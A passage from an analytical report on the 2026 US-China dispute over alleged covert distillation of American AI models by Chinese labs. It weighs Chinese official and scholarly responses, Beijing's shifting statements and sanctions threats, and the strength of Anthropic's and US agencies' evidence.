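4. So China's progress rests on its own engineering.

The first two premises come from researchers at Fudan University, who credit DeepSeek with multi-head latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention, two methods that reduce the memory and computing a model needs to process long texts. They also credit it with a "mixture of experts" architecture, in which only part of the model processes each word. Other researchers developed this architecture long before DeepSeek existed, though the company may well have improved on it.

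Liang and Hu emphasize recognition by other scientists. They cite DeepSeek's *Nature* paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and say that one reviewer, the engineer Lewis Tunstall, judged that R1's methods did not depend on distilling OpenAI's systems. They also cite DeepSeek's research on long texts, which won a best paper award at a leading language technology conference with more than 8,300 submissions. They write that more than half of the first authors at that conference worked at Chinese institutions.

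The *Nature* paper came out in September 2025. They wrongly date it to September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released the model it describes. The error matters a little because they say that published research "soon" challenged OpenAI's January 2025 claim that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The peer-reviewed version they rely on appeared about eight months after that claim.

Researchers at Fudan University also cite market evidence, reporting that developers had made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 27,000 of Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek was charging $3.48 per million output tokens for its new V4-Pro, much less than the leading American companies charged for similar products. These figures show that people want Chinese models, but they don't show where the models' abilities came from. Low prices are also part of the American complaint, since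 the US government says distillation helps make them possible.

The premise about architecture is much stronger, because distillation trains a model on another model's written answers, which don't reveal how that model is built. But a company can invent its own architecture and still take some of its training data from a competitor, so even a long list of inventions doesn't rule out distillation.

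The two sources also draw different conclusions. Liang and Hu dispute the claim that China's progress "hinges on" distillation, and credit that progress to Chinese scientists. The claim they dispute is easier to refute than the one in the April memo, in which Kratsios said only that distilled products seem comparable on selected benchmarks. Fudan University's researchers conclude that the Americans are "overestimating the actual role" of distillation, which is more defensible and implies that distillation plays some role.

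### Protecting investments and preparing sanctions

The last argument is about why Washington made the accusation:

1. American companies have spent so much on frontier models that a cheap rival with similar abilities threatens their returns.
2. They therefore want the government to hold such rivals back.
3. Washington also wants to keep its lead over China, but struggles to win support for blocking trade and scientific exchange.
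4. Accusations of theft, and warnings about national security, give it a justification.
5. So the accusation serves to protect American investments and to prepare the ground for sanctions.

The economic argument comes from researchers at Fudan University, who put the cost of training one frontier model at billions or even tens of billions of dollars. They reason that cheap imitation would turn that spending from an advantage into a burden. Most of the political arguments come from scholars whom People's Daily Online interviewed in June. Li Yan, the source of the third and fourth premises, heads the institute that studies technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University said that what he called smear campaigns were meant to push the US government towards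 tougher sanctions and to hinder Chinese companies abroad so that American ones keep their market share.

Lu was referring to a social media campaign that People's Daily Online had described two weeks earlier. The outlet, relying on reporting by the American journalist Taylor Lorenz in *Wired*, said that a group called Build American AI had paid influencers to praise American AI and then to present Chinese AI as a threat, with offers of about $5,000 per TikTok video. The group has links to a political fund whose backers include an OpenAI co-founder and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. People's Daily Online accused the United States of "threat inflation" that helps its AI industry win export controls and lighter regulation at home.

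If Lorenz's reporting is right, some American AI investors were paying for anti-Chinese publicity, and it is fair to ask what they wanted in return. But the connection with distillation is loose. The article's sample script is about China taking jobs and personal data, and the backers it names do not include Anthropic, which had made the most detailed distillation accusation.

The evidence about sanctions is more direct. Kratsios promised in the memo to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, and Congress was already considering a bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Liang and Hu infer a "coordinated push" because, they say, the House Foreign Affairs Committee introduced the bill on 23 April, the same day as the memo. That date is wrong, as The Next Web reports that the bill was introduced on 15 April. According to Fudan University, the committee advanced it on 22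 April along with two bills on chip exports, the same day that the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation.

Correcting the dates barely weakens the argument, because the House, the Senate and the White House still all acted within two days. The Fudan researchers also mention a State Department cable telling diplomats to raise the issue abroad. Coordination is plausible, but American companies had been complaining publicly since February, and those complaints could have prompted each part of the government to act separately.

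Washington was less single-minded than the Chinese articles suggest. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the Associated Press that it was hard to say how far the bill would get and that Trump might not want to upset Xi before visiting Beijing (Michigan Public, 2026).

The argument's main weakness is that a self-interested accusation can still be true. A company whose model really had been copied would have the same commercial reasons to lobby for protection.

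The argument about Chinese engineering is also in tension with the Fudan researchers' explanation of the American companies' anxiety. They say the companies are anxious because a competitor could acquire similar capabilities through distillation at very low cost, but elsewhere in the paper they say that distillation cannot transfer core capabilities. If it cannot, the companies should have much less to fear. One could reconcile the two claims by arguing that the companies really fear Chinese engineering and are using distillation as an excuse. This would be the best version of the argument for Beijing, but the paper does not state it explicitly.

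### What the scholars concede

Researchers at Fudan University admit much that Guo did not. They call distillation a "shortcut for model training" and say that Western researchers trained on GPT outputs, yet Washington calls it theft when Chinese companies "follow this same path". This argument assumes that Chinese companies do follow it.

Near the end, the researchers write that American measures against distillation may in the short term cause a sudden rise in "alignment costs" late in training, when developers shape how a model behaves, and "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data". Such a gap would be hard to explain unless developers had been getting a significant amount of that data from American models. The researchers name no company that did so and say nothing from their own knowledge about false accounts. Their forecast is not a confession, but it gives little support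 to the claim that the accusation is "groundless".

Liang and Hu's position is much closer to the ministry's. They almost always put "distillation" in quotation marks, and they defend DeepSeek by arguing that it did not need the method. They treat distillation as an embarrassing allegation, whereas the Fudan article describes it as normal practice. Together, the two articles leave it unclear whether Chinese companies should deny the practice or defend it.

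Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing were also milder than the officials. Xiao Qian, in *South China Morning Post* remarks quoted by ASIS International, left open whether the American claims were fully substantiated. In the June interviews for People's Daily Online, Chen Qi spoke of common interests and cooperation in non-sensitive areas. The same passage says the two countries' different political systems make "competition and concerns understandable".

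The most likely reason for the difference is that the two groups have different readers. People who follow AI research closely know that developers train on each other's outputs, so they would trust a university centre less if it flatly denied this. A foreign ministry spokesperson risks more by conceding the point, because journalists would report it as China's admission. Officials eventually adopted part of the scholars' position. In September, the commerce ministry called distillation a "common practice" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry also called it "essentially a neutral technical approach" (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, *Global Times*, 2026).

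### Chinese commentary that departs from the line

On the day of Guo's answer, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba, ran a story with a very different emphasis. The headline, preserved in a notice on the website of CSET, Toner's research centre, is *US crackdown threat could shake out China's 'distillation' AI copycats* (2026). It describes some Chinese developers as copycats and attributes to "analysts" the prediction that the threat of a US crackdown could force them out. Toner was one of those analysts, so the story is weak evidence of Chinese opinion, although a Chinese-owned newspaper did print it.

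More of the disagreement appears in Chinese-language commentary from February, before the White House was involved. According to ChinaTalk, people in China saw Anthropic's talk of security as a pretext for a political attack. Chinese readers already had reasons to dislike the company, which had restricted access for Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 and lobbied for tighter limits on China's computing power. But the commentators disagreed about why Anthropic had spoken up, and one took its reasons seriously.

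36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, interpreted Anthropic's accusations as lobbying, in which the company invoked the Chinese threat to get its way in a contract dispute. On the day Anthropic published the accusations, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had summoned the company to the Pentagon to demand that it remove Claude's safeguards for military use.

Anthropic said that it could use data about requests to trace some of the distillation activity to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories. Guanxin, a column on the nationalist website Guancha, called this an advertisement for open-source AI, because customers of a closed model can never be sure who is watching them. ChinaTalk found the point "a bit presumptuous", since developers of open models also sell access through APIs and can see just as much. Guanxin's argument therefore works only for people who run an open model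 on their own machines. It also depends on Anthropic being able to trace its users, and accepting that makes it harder to defend the accused laboratories.

The clearest departure came from another Guancha column, Xinzhi Observatory. Its writer argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards highly capable AI as dangerous in anybody's hands, and that the company was worried about "capability proliferation" rather than hostile to any particular nation. On this view, Anthropic was being consistent when it criticised Chinese companies for distillation and refused the American military unrestricted use of its models. But the writer thought the company had, in practice, joined in America's narrative of technological competition with China.

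Xinzhi Observatory's explanation fits the facts better than 36Kr's. Anthropic restricted Chinese-controlled companies months before the confrontation at the Pentagon, and a company that only wanted to keep a military contract would have had an easier way to do it than accusing DeepSeek. The two columns disagree about Anthropic's motives, but neither comes from inside an accused laboratory, and their writers had little evidence of what the Chinese companies did beyond Anthropic's own account.

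## How Beijing's official position changed from May to November 2026

After Guo's answer of 24 April, Chinese officials seem to have said nothing in public about distillation for twelve weeks, until July. The commerce ministry soon took over from the foreign ministry in leading the response. By September, the commerce ministry was defending distillation as normal practice and promising to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. During the same period, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and each president visited the other's country.

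### From the Beijing summit to the Shanghai conference

Trump's visit to China from 13 to 15 May was the first by a US president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). On 19 May the state broadcaster CCTV asked Guo about reports that the two sides had discussed AI regulation. He replied that the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said much the same (The Star, *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance*, 2026), so both governments backed the agreement.

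Guo did not mention the White House's accusation, but the summit gave Beijing an argument it did not have in April. When the commerce ministry objected to American action on AI in July, September, October and November, it appealed to what the two presidents had agreed. Guo's account does not suggest that they settled anything about distillation, so it is unclear what promise Washington would have broken.

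The foreign ministry's tone stayed mild into the summer. On 5 June, Mao Ning answered a general question about AI by saying that it should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). She used the rest of her answer to promote the World AI Conference, which China was to host in Shanghai in July. When Xi opened the conference on 17 July, he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and urged governments to oppose overstretching the idea of national security, according to Ma and Zhang's *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). The "single country" was presumably the United States.

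The next day the foreign ministry returned to the subject of distillation. It said that certain countries and companies were hyping "the so-called concept of distillation" to belittle (矮化, *ǎihuà*, literally "to dwarf") China's capacity for independent innovation, according to *外交部驳斥“蒸馏论”* ("Foreign ministry rebuts the 'distillation theory'", 2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV. The ministry called the motive 居心叵测 (*jūxīn pǒcè*), a set phrase for hidden ill intent. This may be the first time a Chinese official used the word "distillation" in the dispute. Guo had already complained in April that Washington was slandering Chinese achievements, but the ministry now aimed the complaint at American companies too.

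Phoenix TV does not name the speaker. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin is the most likely candidate because he addressed representatives of around 80 countries and international organisations at the conference that day. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's English account of his remarks, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), does not mention distillation. If he was the speaker, the ministry left its sharpest remark out of the version most foreigners would read.

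### July: the commerce ministry takes over

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and within a week a White House official accused the company of building it by covert distillation. On 23 July, AFP asked the foreign ministry to comment. Spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China's AI came from "self-reliance and strength in science and technology", and that China opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing trade and tech issues", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 23, 2026* (2026). He did not name Moonshot, mention distillation or call the accusation false.

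That answer was weaker than Guo's in April, although the American charge had become more specific. The ministry may have wanted to avoid jeopardizing Xi's trip to the United States. Three days earlier, when Bloomberg asked whether the trip was still on track, Lin had said that the two sides were "in communication" about meetings between the presidents that year (China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026)). He may also have known that another ministry was preparing a fuller reply.

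The commerce ministry published the statement on 27 July. ICT Business' *China Responds to US AI Sanctions Threat* reported that Bessent had written on X the week before that sanctions and trade restrictions were possible if covert distillation by Chinese companies amounted to intellectual property theft. Washington had moved from accusations to talk of sanctions, which the commerce ministry handles.

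The ministry said that the American charges and threats "lack factual basis, have no legal grounding, and apply double standards in practice", according to MOFCOM. It called them "AI hegemonism". Guo had stopped at that kind of denial in April. The commerce ministry went on to give reasons:

- Chinese companies release their models very soon after comparable American ones, and some Chinese models already lead in certain capabilities. The ministry's example of Chinese progress was front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see.
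- Many American companies have themselves distilled Chinese models.
- Nearly 200 American start-ups had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.
- Some large American multinationals had called distillation a widely used technique.

Only the point about release dates bears on whether the copying happened. A short gap leaves little time to collect a new model's answers and train on them, so it counts somewhat against the claim that a Chinese company copied that model. It doesn't count against the company having copied the same developer's previous model. The claim about leading capabilities does no more to rule out distillation than the scholars' lists of Chinese inventions did.

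The ministry introduced its counter-accusation with "It is understood that" and named no American company. Its appeal to American business was more convincing, because the start-ups were criticising their own government and stood to lose from sanctions. But they were defending their access to Chinese models, and may not have known or cared how the developers had trained them.

The ministry ended with a threat. If any American action caused "substantive harm to China's interests", China would take "all necessary measures".

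### Three replies on 9 September

On 8 September, three American security agencies issued a joint advisory about industrial-scale distillation. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Three Chinese offices answered the next day, and their replies differed considerably.

Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Sputnik that America's "hyping of the so-called 'distillation' concept" was a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. The phrase about hyping matches a July Phoenix TV report from Shanghai, and the rest of his reply mostly repeated earlier ministry answers, including Guo's.

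On September 9, Mao Ning answered a question from AFP at the foreign ministry's press conference by asking the United States to "stop leveling false allegations to smear China". She said that the two countries, as major powers in AI, "should step up cooperation" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026). When AFP had asked her about distillation in February, she had said she was not familiar with it. In September she stated a position, but she still avoided the word "distillation" and made no threat.

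Her answer, like Guo's, circulated in more than one English version. The ministry's official English version uses "false allegations", a stronger denial than the "unfounded accusations" in China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) and Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

Global Times reported that Mao also said she had not read the specific reports, which would mean she called the allegations false without reading them. The ministry's transcript does not include this remark in her answer on distillation, but it does include her saying "I'm not familiar with the specifics" in reply to AFP's previous question, about a hacking tool aimed at the Chinese app WeChat. The newspaper may have combined the two answers, or the ministry may have edited the transcript.

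The commerce ministry's reply was by far the longest. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, gives the Chinese text with an English translation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry again said the charge had no basis in fact or law. It then described distillation as "a common practice through which AI models learn from one another" and argued that the technique makes learning more efficient and helps poorer countries share in AI.

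In July the ministry had only cited unnamed American multinationals as calling distillation normal. In September it called distillation normal itself and gave reasons for thinking the practice good. It also made its counter-accusation more firmly, saying that American companies' own research reports, which it did not name, disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models.

The ministry complained that some American AI companies abuse their strong position by putting 霸王条款 (*bàwáng tiáokuǎn*, literally "overlord clauses") into their user agreements. Chinese consumers use the phrase for one-sided terms that a powerful seller imposes. The ministry gave "broad geographic restrictions" as an example and suspected Washington of using the distillation charge to endorse such terms. Xinhua left this complaint out of its English report, so many foreign readers probably missed it.

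The US accusation relies heavily on the claim that the distillation was done without permission, a point Guo ignored in April. Five months later, the commerce ministry was disputing whether American companies had the right to refuse permission.

### Denying distillation and defending it

As early as July, CSET noticed a tension in the commerce ministry's first statement. In a note to its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), CSET observed that the ministry "flatly rejects" the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. If the practice is that common, it would be odd for Chinese companies not to have distilled American models, particularly when the most capable teacher models are American.

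The two claims don't strictly contradict each other. Most people in a city may drive, and a particular driver may still be innocent of speeding. The best reading for Beijing treats the American charge as much narrower than "Chinese companies distil":

1. Distillation is a neutral technique, and developers everywhere use it, including Chinese ones.
2. Washington alleges something more, namely extraction of American models on an "industrial scale" that amounts to an attack or to theft.
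3. It has not proved the scale, and no law makes training on a model's answers theft.
4. Where a user agreement forbids the practice, the agreement is unfair.
5. So the ministry can deny the charge and still defend the technique.

Lawyers routinely argue that a defendant did not do something and that, if he did, it was lawful. The September text fits this kind of argument quite well. The ministry put "industrial-scale" in quotation marks each time it rejected the charge, which leaves room for distillation on a smaller scale. It also said that developers worldwide use the technique, and made no exception for China.

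In its July statement, the ministry treated "distillation" as a label Washington had applied to Chinese companies, and its argument about release dates makes sense only as a denial that those companies had copied American models. CSET's description of the statement is therefore fair. Between July and September, the ministry seems to have moved from denying the practice toward denying that it was wrong. Liu Chang was still dismissing "the so-called 'distillation' concept" on the day the commerce ministry praised distillation.

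On this reading, Beijing's position is consistent, but the ministry no longer denies that Chinese companies trained on American models' answers, and Guo's "groundless" applies only to the claims about scale and legality. The complaint about geographic restrictions weakens the denial further, because a government has little reason to criticize those restrictions in a statement about distillation unless they hindered something its companies wanted to do. The complaint is not an admission, since the restrictions also shut out ordinary Chinese customers and the ministry could be objecting on their behalf.

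The reading also does not address the hardest part of the American case to answer, the alleged use of false accounts and disguised traffic. The ministry mentioned neither in either statement. A company that thinks a contract is unfair can challenge it or decline to sign it instead.

### Talks and visits continued

Eleven days after the threat of countermeasures, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. The meeting was mainly about trade, but the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The one-sentence account leaves unclear whether they discussed distillation.

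Xi then visited the United States. Trump had invited him for 24 September, India Weekly reported after the May summit. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the China-US AI dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo favoured the United Nations as the main channel but said China was willing to continue exchanges with Washington through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called such exchanges part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", the phrase the presidents had adopted in May.

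Wang Yi, the foreign minister, was warmer still on 23 October. He told two American visitors, the columnist Thomas Friedman and John Thornton of the Asia Society, that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI well together. He also proposed that the two countries discuss rules that could apply worldwide (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). The visitors congratulated him on Xi's "successful visit". Only three days earlier, the commerce ministry had protested against new American sanctions.

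Xi, Wang and He did not mention distillation in their reported remarks and left the dispute to spokespersons. This division of labour, which is common in diplomacy, let Beijing answer every accusation without putting the visits at risk. It also makes the commerce ministry's angry statements an unreliable measure of the overall relationship.

### How the threats changed

In October, the commerce ministry protested against a US order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, and against recent US sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets. It called the order discriminatory and the sanctions "malicious", and demanded that Washington revoke the restrictions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also asked Washington to make good use of the AI dialogue.

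On 17 November the ministry protested again, this time over limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The report in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) has another conditional threat. The wording of the four threats varied:

| Date | What prompted it | Condition | What China would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Bessent's talk of sanctions | An action does "substantive harm" to China's interests | "All necessary measures" |
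| 9 September | The joint advisory | Washington acts against Chinese AI companies "under the pretext" of fighting distillation | Resolute countermeasures |
| 20 October | The agency ban and the sanctions over trade secrets | None | "All necessary measures" |
| 17 November | Limits on remote access to chips | Washington insists "on going its own way" | "Countermeasures" |

Guo had made no threat in April. The September threat was the firmest of the four and the only one the ministry tied to distillation. It used the verb 反制 (*fǎnzhì*), to hit back, whereas "necessary measures" can mean as little as another protest. The ministry described the conduct it was warning against as 遏压, containing and suppressing, the word Guo had used in April.

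When Washington then imposed sanctions for stealing trade secrets, the ministry went back to the vaguer phrase it had used in July. A likely reason is that Xi had just visited the United States and China was about to host the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen in November. The ministry could also argue that its September condition had not been met, because sanctions for stealing trade secrets need not concern distillation, and Xinhua's account of the October protest does not mention the word. That explanation is less likely, because the ministry had spent months treating "distillation" and "theft" as two labels for one American campaign.

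### What Chinese law allows

Beijing has the legal means to carry out its threats. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire*, a briefing by an American law firm, describes three lists that China has created since 2020:

| Instrument | Who runs it | Whom it can target | Main penalties | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Foreign ministry | People and organisations that help to draft, approve or carry out foreign measures against China | Travel bans, frozen assets, bans on doing business | 39 |
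| Unreliable Entity List | Commerce ministry | Foreign organisations that China regards as endangering its sovereignty or development | Limits on trade and investment, travel limits, fines | 76 |
| Export control list | Commerce ministry | Foreign buyers that break China's rules on end use or threaten its security | Bans or limits on dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses | 82 |

As written, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law fits this dispute best because it covers officials who write or approve sanctions on Chinese AI companies. But China has used the first two lists cautiously, mostly against defence companies and often over arms sales to Taiwan. WilmerHale judged a December 2025 round of such sanctions largely symbolic because the companies did little business in China and the individuals probably had no assets there.

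American AI developers would be difficult targets for the same reason. Anthropic already bars customers in China, so shutting it out of the Chinese market would cost it almost nothing. Restricting exports to the firms that supply American data centres could hurt them much more, but it would endanger the October 2025 trade truce, which had eased restrictions on rare earth exports.

China retaliated against the United States once during these months, but over a different grievance. In June Washington put Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and others on a list of companies it regards as linked to the Chinese military. The foreign ministry protested on 9 June, according to GMT8 Press' *The U.S. includes Alibaba, BYD, and others in the "military-related" list* (2026). On 22 June the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities, and the finance ministry barred the products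 of 46 American companies from government procurement. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said the list had left China "no choice but to take countermeasures", and described all the American companies as military-related.

As of early December, Beijing does not appear to have used any of these powers over distillation. The commerce ministry announced "adjustment measures" to the Unreliable Entity List on 13 November, according to a list of its statements, but the announcement's title does not mention AI. An adjustment can also loosen restrictions, and China had suspended measures against five parties under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law after the October 2025 truce. Beijing normally publicises its retaliation and gives a reason, so the lack of any such announcement is fairly good evidence that it did not retaliate over distillation. In June it moved from protest to penalties in thirteen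 days, but four weeks after its October protest the commerce ministry was still describing countermeasures as a future step.

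## Whether the accusation is groundless

Whether Guo was right to call the accusation groundless on 24 April depends on which accusation he meant. American officials and companies have made three, and each needs different evidence:

1. Chinese companies queried American models covertly and on a large scale.
2. They trained their own models on the answers.
3. The Chinese government knew about this or directed it.

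An American developer can see the requests sent to its servers, so it is well placed to know about covert querying. It normally can't see what a customer does with the answers, and it has no special knowledge of what Chinese officials know.

### What was public when Guo spoke

The complaints were more than a year old by April 2026. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* traces them to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers observed people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

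OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee on China in February 2026. In the memo, as quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect American models' outputs "for distillation" and used intermediaries to get around OpenAI's restrictions. TechInformed dates the memo to 12 February and quotes OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride".

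Anthropic published a more detailed account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), eleven days later. The company said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Request metadata, which it traced to specific researchers |
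| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's public product plans |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the total. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone collecting the best available answers would do that, but so would any heavy user who wanted the newest model. The repetitive prompts are stronger evidence. Anthropic described variations of the same request arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, and ordinary customers have little reason to send requests that way.

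Anthropic said it was publishing the post "to make the evidence available", but the post only describes the evidence. It gives the counts, the types of clue, and one prompt approximating those Anthropic had seen. Anthropic withheld the logs, account records, network addresses, and the names of the researchers and of the "industry partners" who it says saw the same actors. There are ordinary reasons for this, since the details would help future offenders avoid detection and would expose individuals. Without them, though, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the link between the accounts and the companies.

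The White House added no public evidence in April. Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026) said the allegation appeared to be based on American companies' suspicions.

Even so, the accusation was not literally groundless, given what was public that day. The company that ran the servers had named three firms, given a figure for each and said how it had identified them. These claims came from a competitor and fell short of proof, but they were grounds for an accusation of covert querying. The ministry knew about them because AFP had asked Mao Ning about them in February.

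Guo had a better case on the other two allegations. Anthropic inferred from the content of the prompts that the companies wanted the answers for training. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody had published evidence that the Chinese state was involved.

### Anthropic's later figures

In a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to a report carried by Euronext. Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. If those dates are correct, the campaign was in its third day when Guo called the US accusation groundless.

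In September the company attributed campaigns to seven laboratories with "high confidence". The figures below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and the last column shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
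| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | – |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | – |

Anthropic attributed about 80 times as much use of Claude to DeepSeek over two weeks in July as it had in total in February. Either DeepSeek's use grew enormously or Anthropic got much better at recognising it.

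The two Alibaba figures are hard to reconcile, and the report doesn't do so. If the June letter covered all exchanges up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million must have come in the following eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, against a reported peak of nearly 3 million. Alibaba may have kept up that pace, but it seems more likely that Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed in June, particularly as Anthropic says Alibaba moved to a second pool of accounts after the first was banned.

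The totals measure unauthorised use of Claude, but the number of answers that reached anyone's training data is smaller and unknown. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, and that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them. Alibaba allegedly used Claude for ordinary research and engineering as well.

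Attribution is harder than the confident wording suggests, because the companies allegedly bought access from the same resellers. Some of the accounts that Anthropic connected with Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account alone doesn't identify a company. Anthropic must have relied on the content of the requests or on other clues, but it published little that would let anyone check. The same report lists web domains and a network address for a fraudulent network of dating apps, but none for the seven laboratories.

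The September report goes well beyond the February post on training, saying that answers from Claude helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. An American developer could know this if a Chinese company's engineers had used its model to build their training system, because their code would have passed through the developer's servers. Anthropic says this happened at SenseTime, which allegedly had Claude write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Records of that work would be far better evidence than any traffic count. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training infrastructure, but does not explain how it knows that Claude's answers were used to train the three Qwen models.

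### The September advisory

The US government's fullest public account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI dated 8 September 2026. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They listed the American models that most of these companies had allegedly used and, in several cases, the Chinese model that benefited.

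Lyngaas wrote in the CNN report *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* that the advisory "puts more evidence behind those accusations". The advisory does add detail, but in its "Attribution" section the agencies assert who was responsible without explaining how they know, and they give no count for any single company.

Some of the details are also wrong or imprecise. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period had ended and seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions and got the dates wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so training on its answers requires no covert access.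 These problems don't clear either company, but they make it harder to accept the agencies' other claims on trust.

A more important gap is that Anthropic's published account does not confirm Washington's most specific charge, which concerns Kimi K3. On 22 July Kratsios wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). The advisory repeats the charge, saying that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic's September report does not say this. It says that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of that class, and the company it describes targeting Fable is Zhipu, which eventually gave up. Its account of Moonshot mentions Opus, a different Claude model. The government may have other sources, or Anthropic may have withheld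 something.

It is unclear how far the government's findings are independent of the companies'. StepFun appears only in the advisory, while Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's report, so the agencies did not simply copy Anthropic's list. But Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the accusations against the five companies on both lists may rest partly on the same evidence.

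### What the Chinese state knew

The advisory says that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies usually use "likely" for a chance of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. The advisory gives no evidence alongside this judgment, and claiming that the government knew what the companies were doing is much weaker than claiming that it directed them. The White House had made neither claim in April, although Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported the memo as an accusation against "China-backed actors".

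The claim about awareness is almost certainly true in a weak sense, since any official who read the news after February knew of the allegation. It is a serious charge only if officials knew what the companies were doing before the Americans said so, or knew more than the Americans had published.

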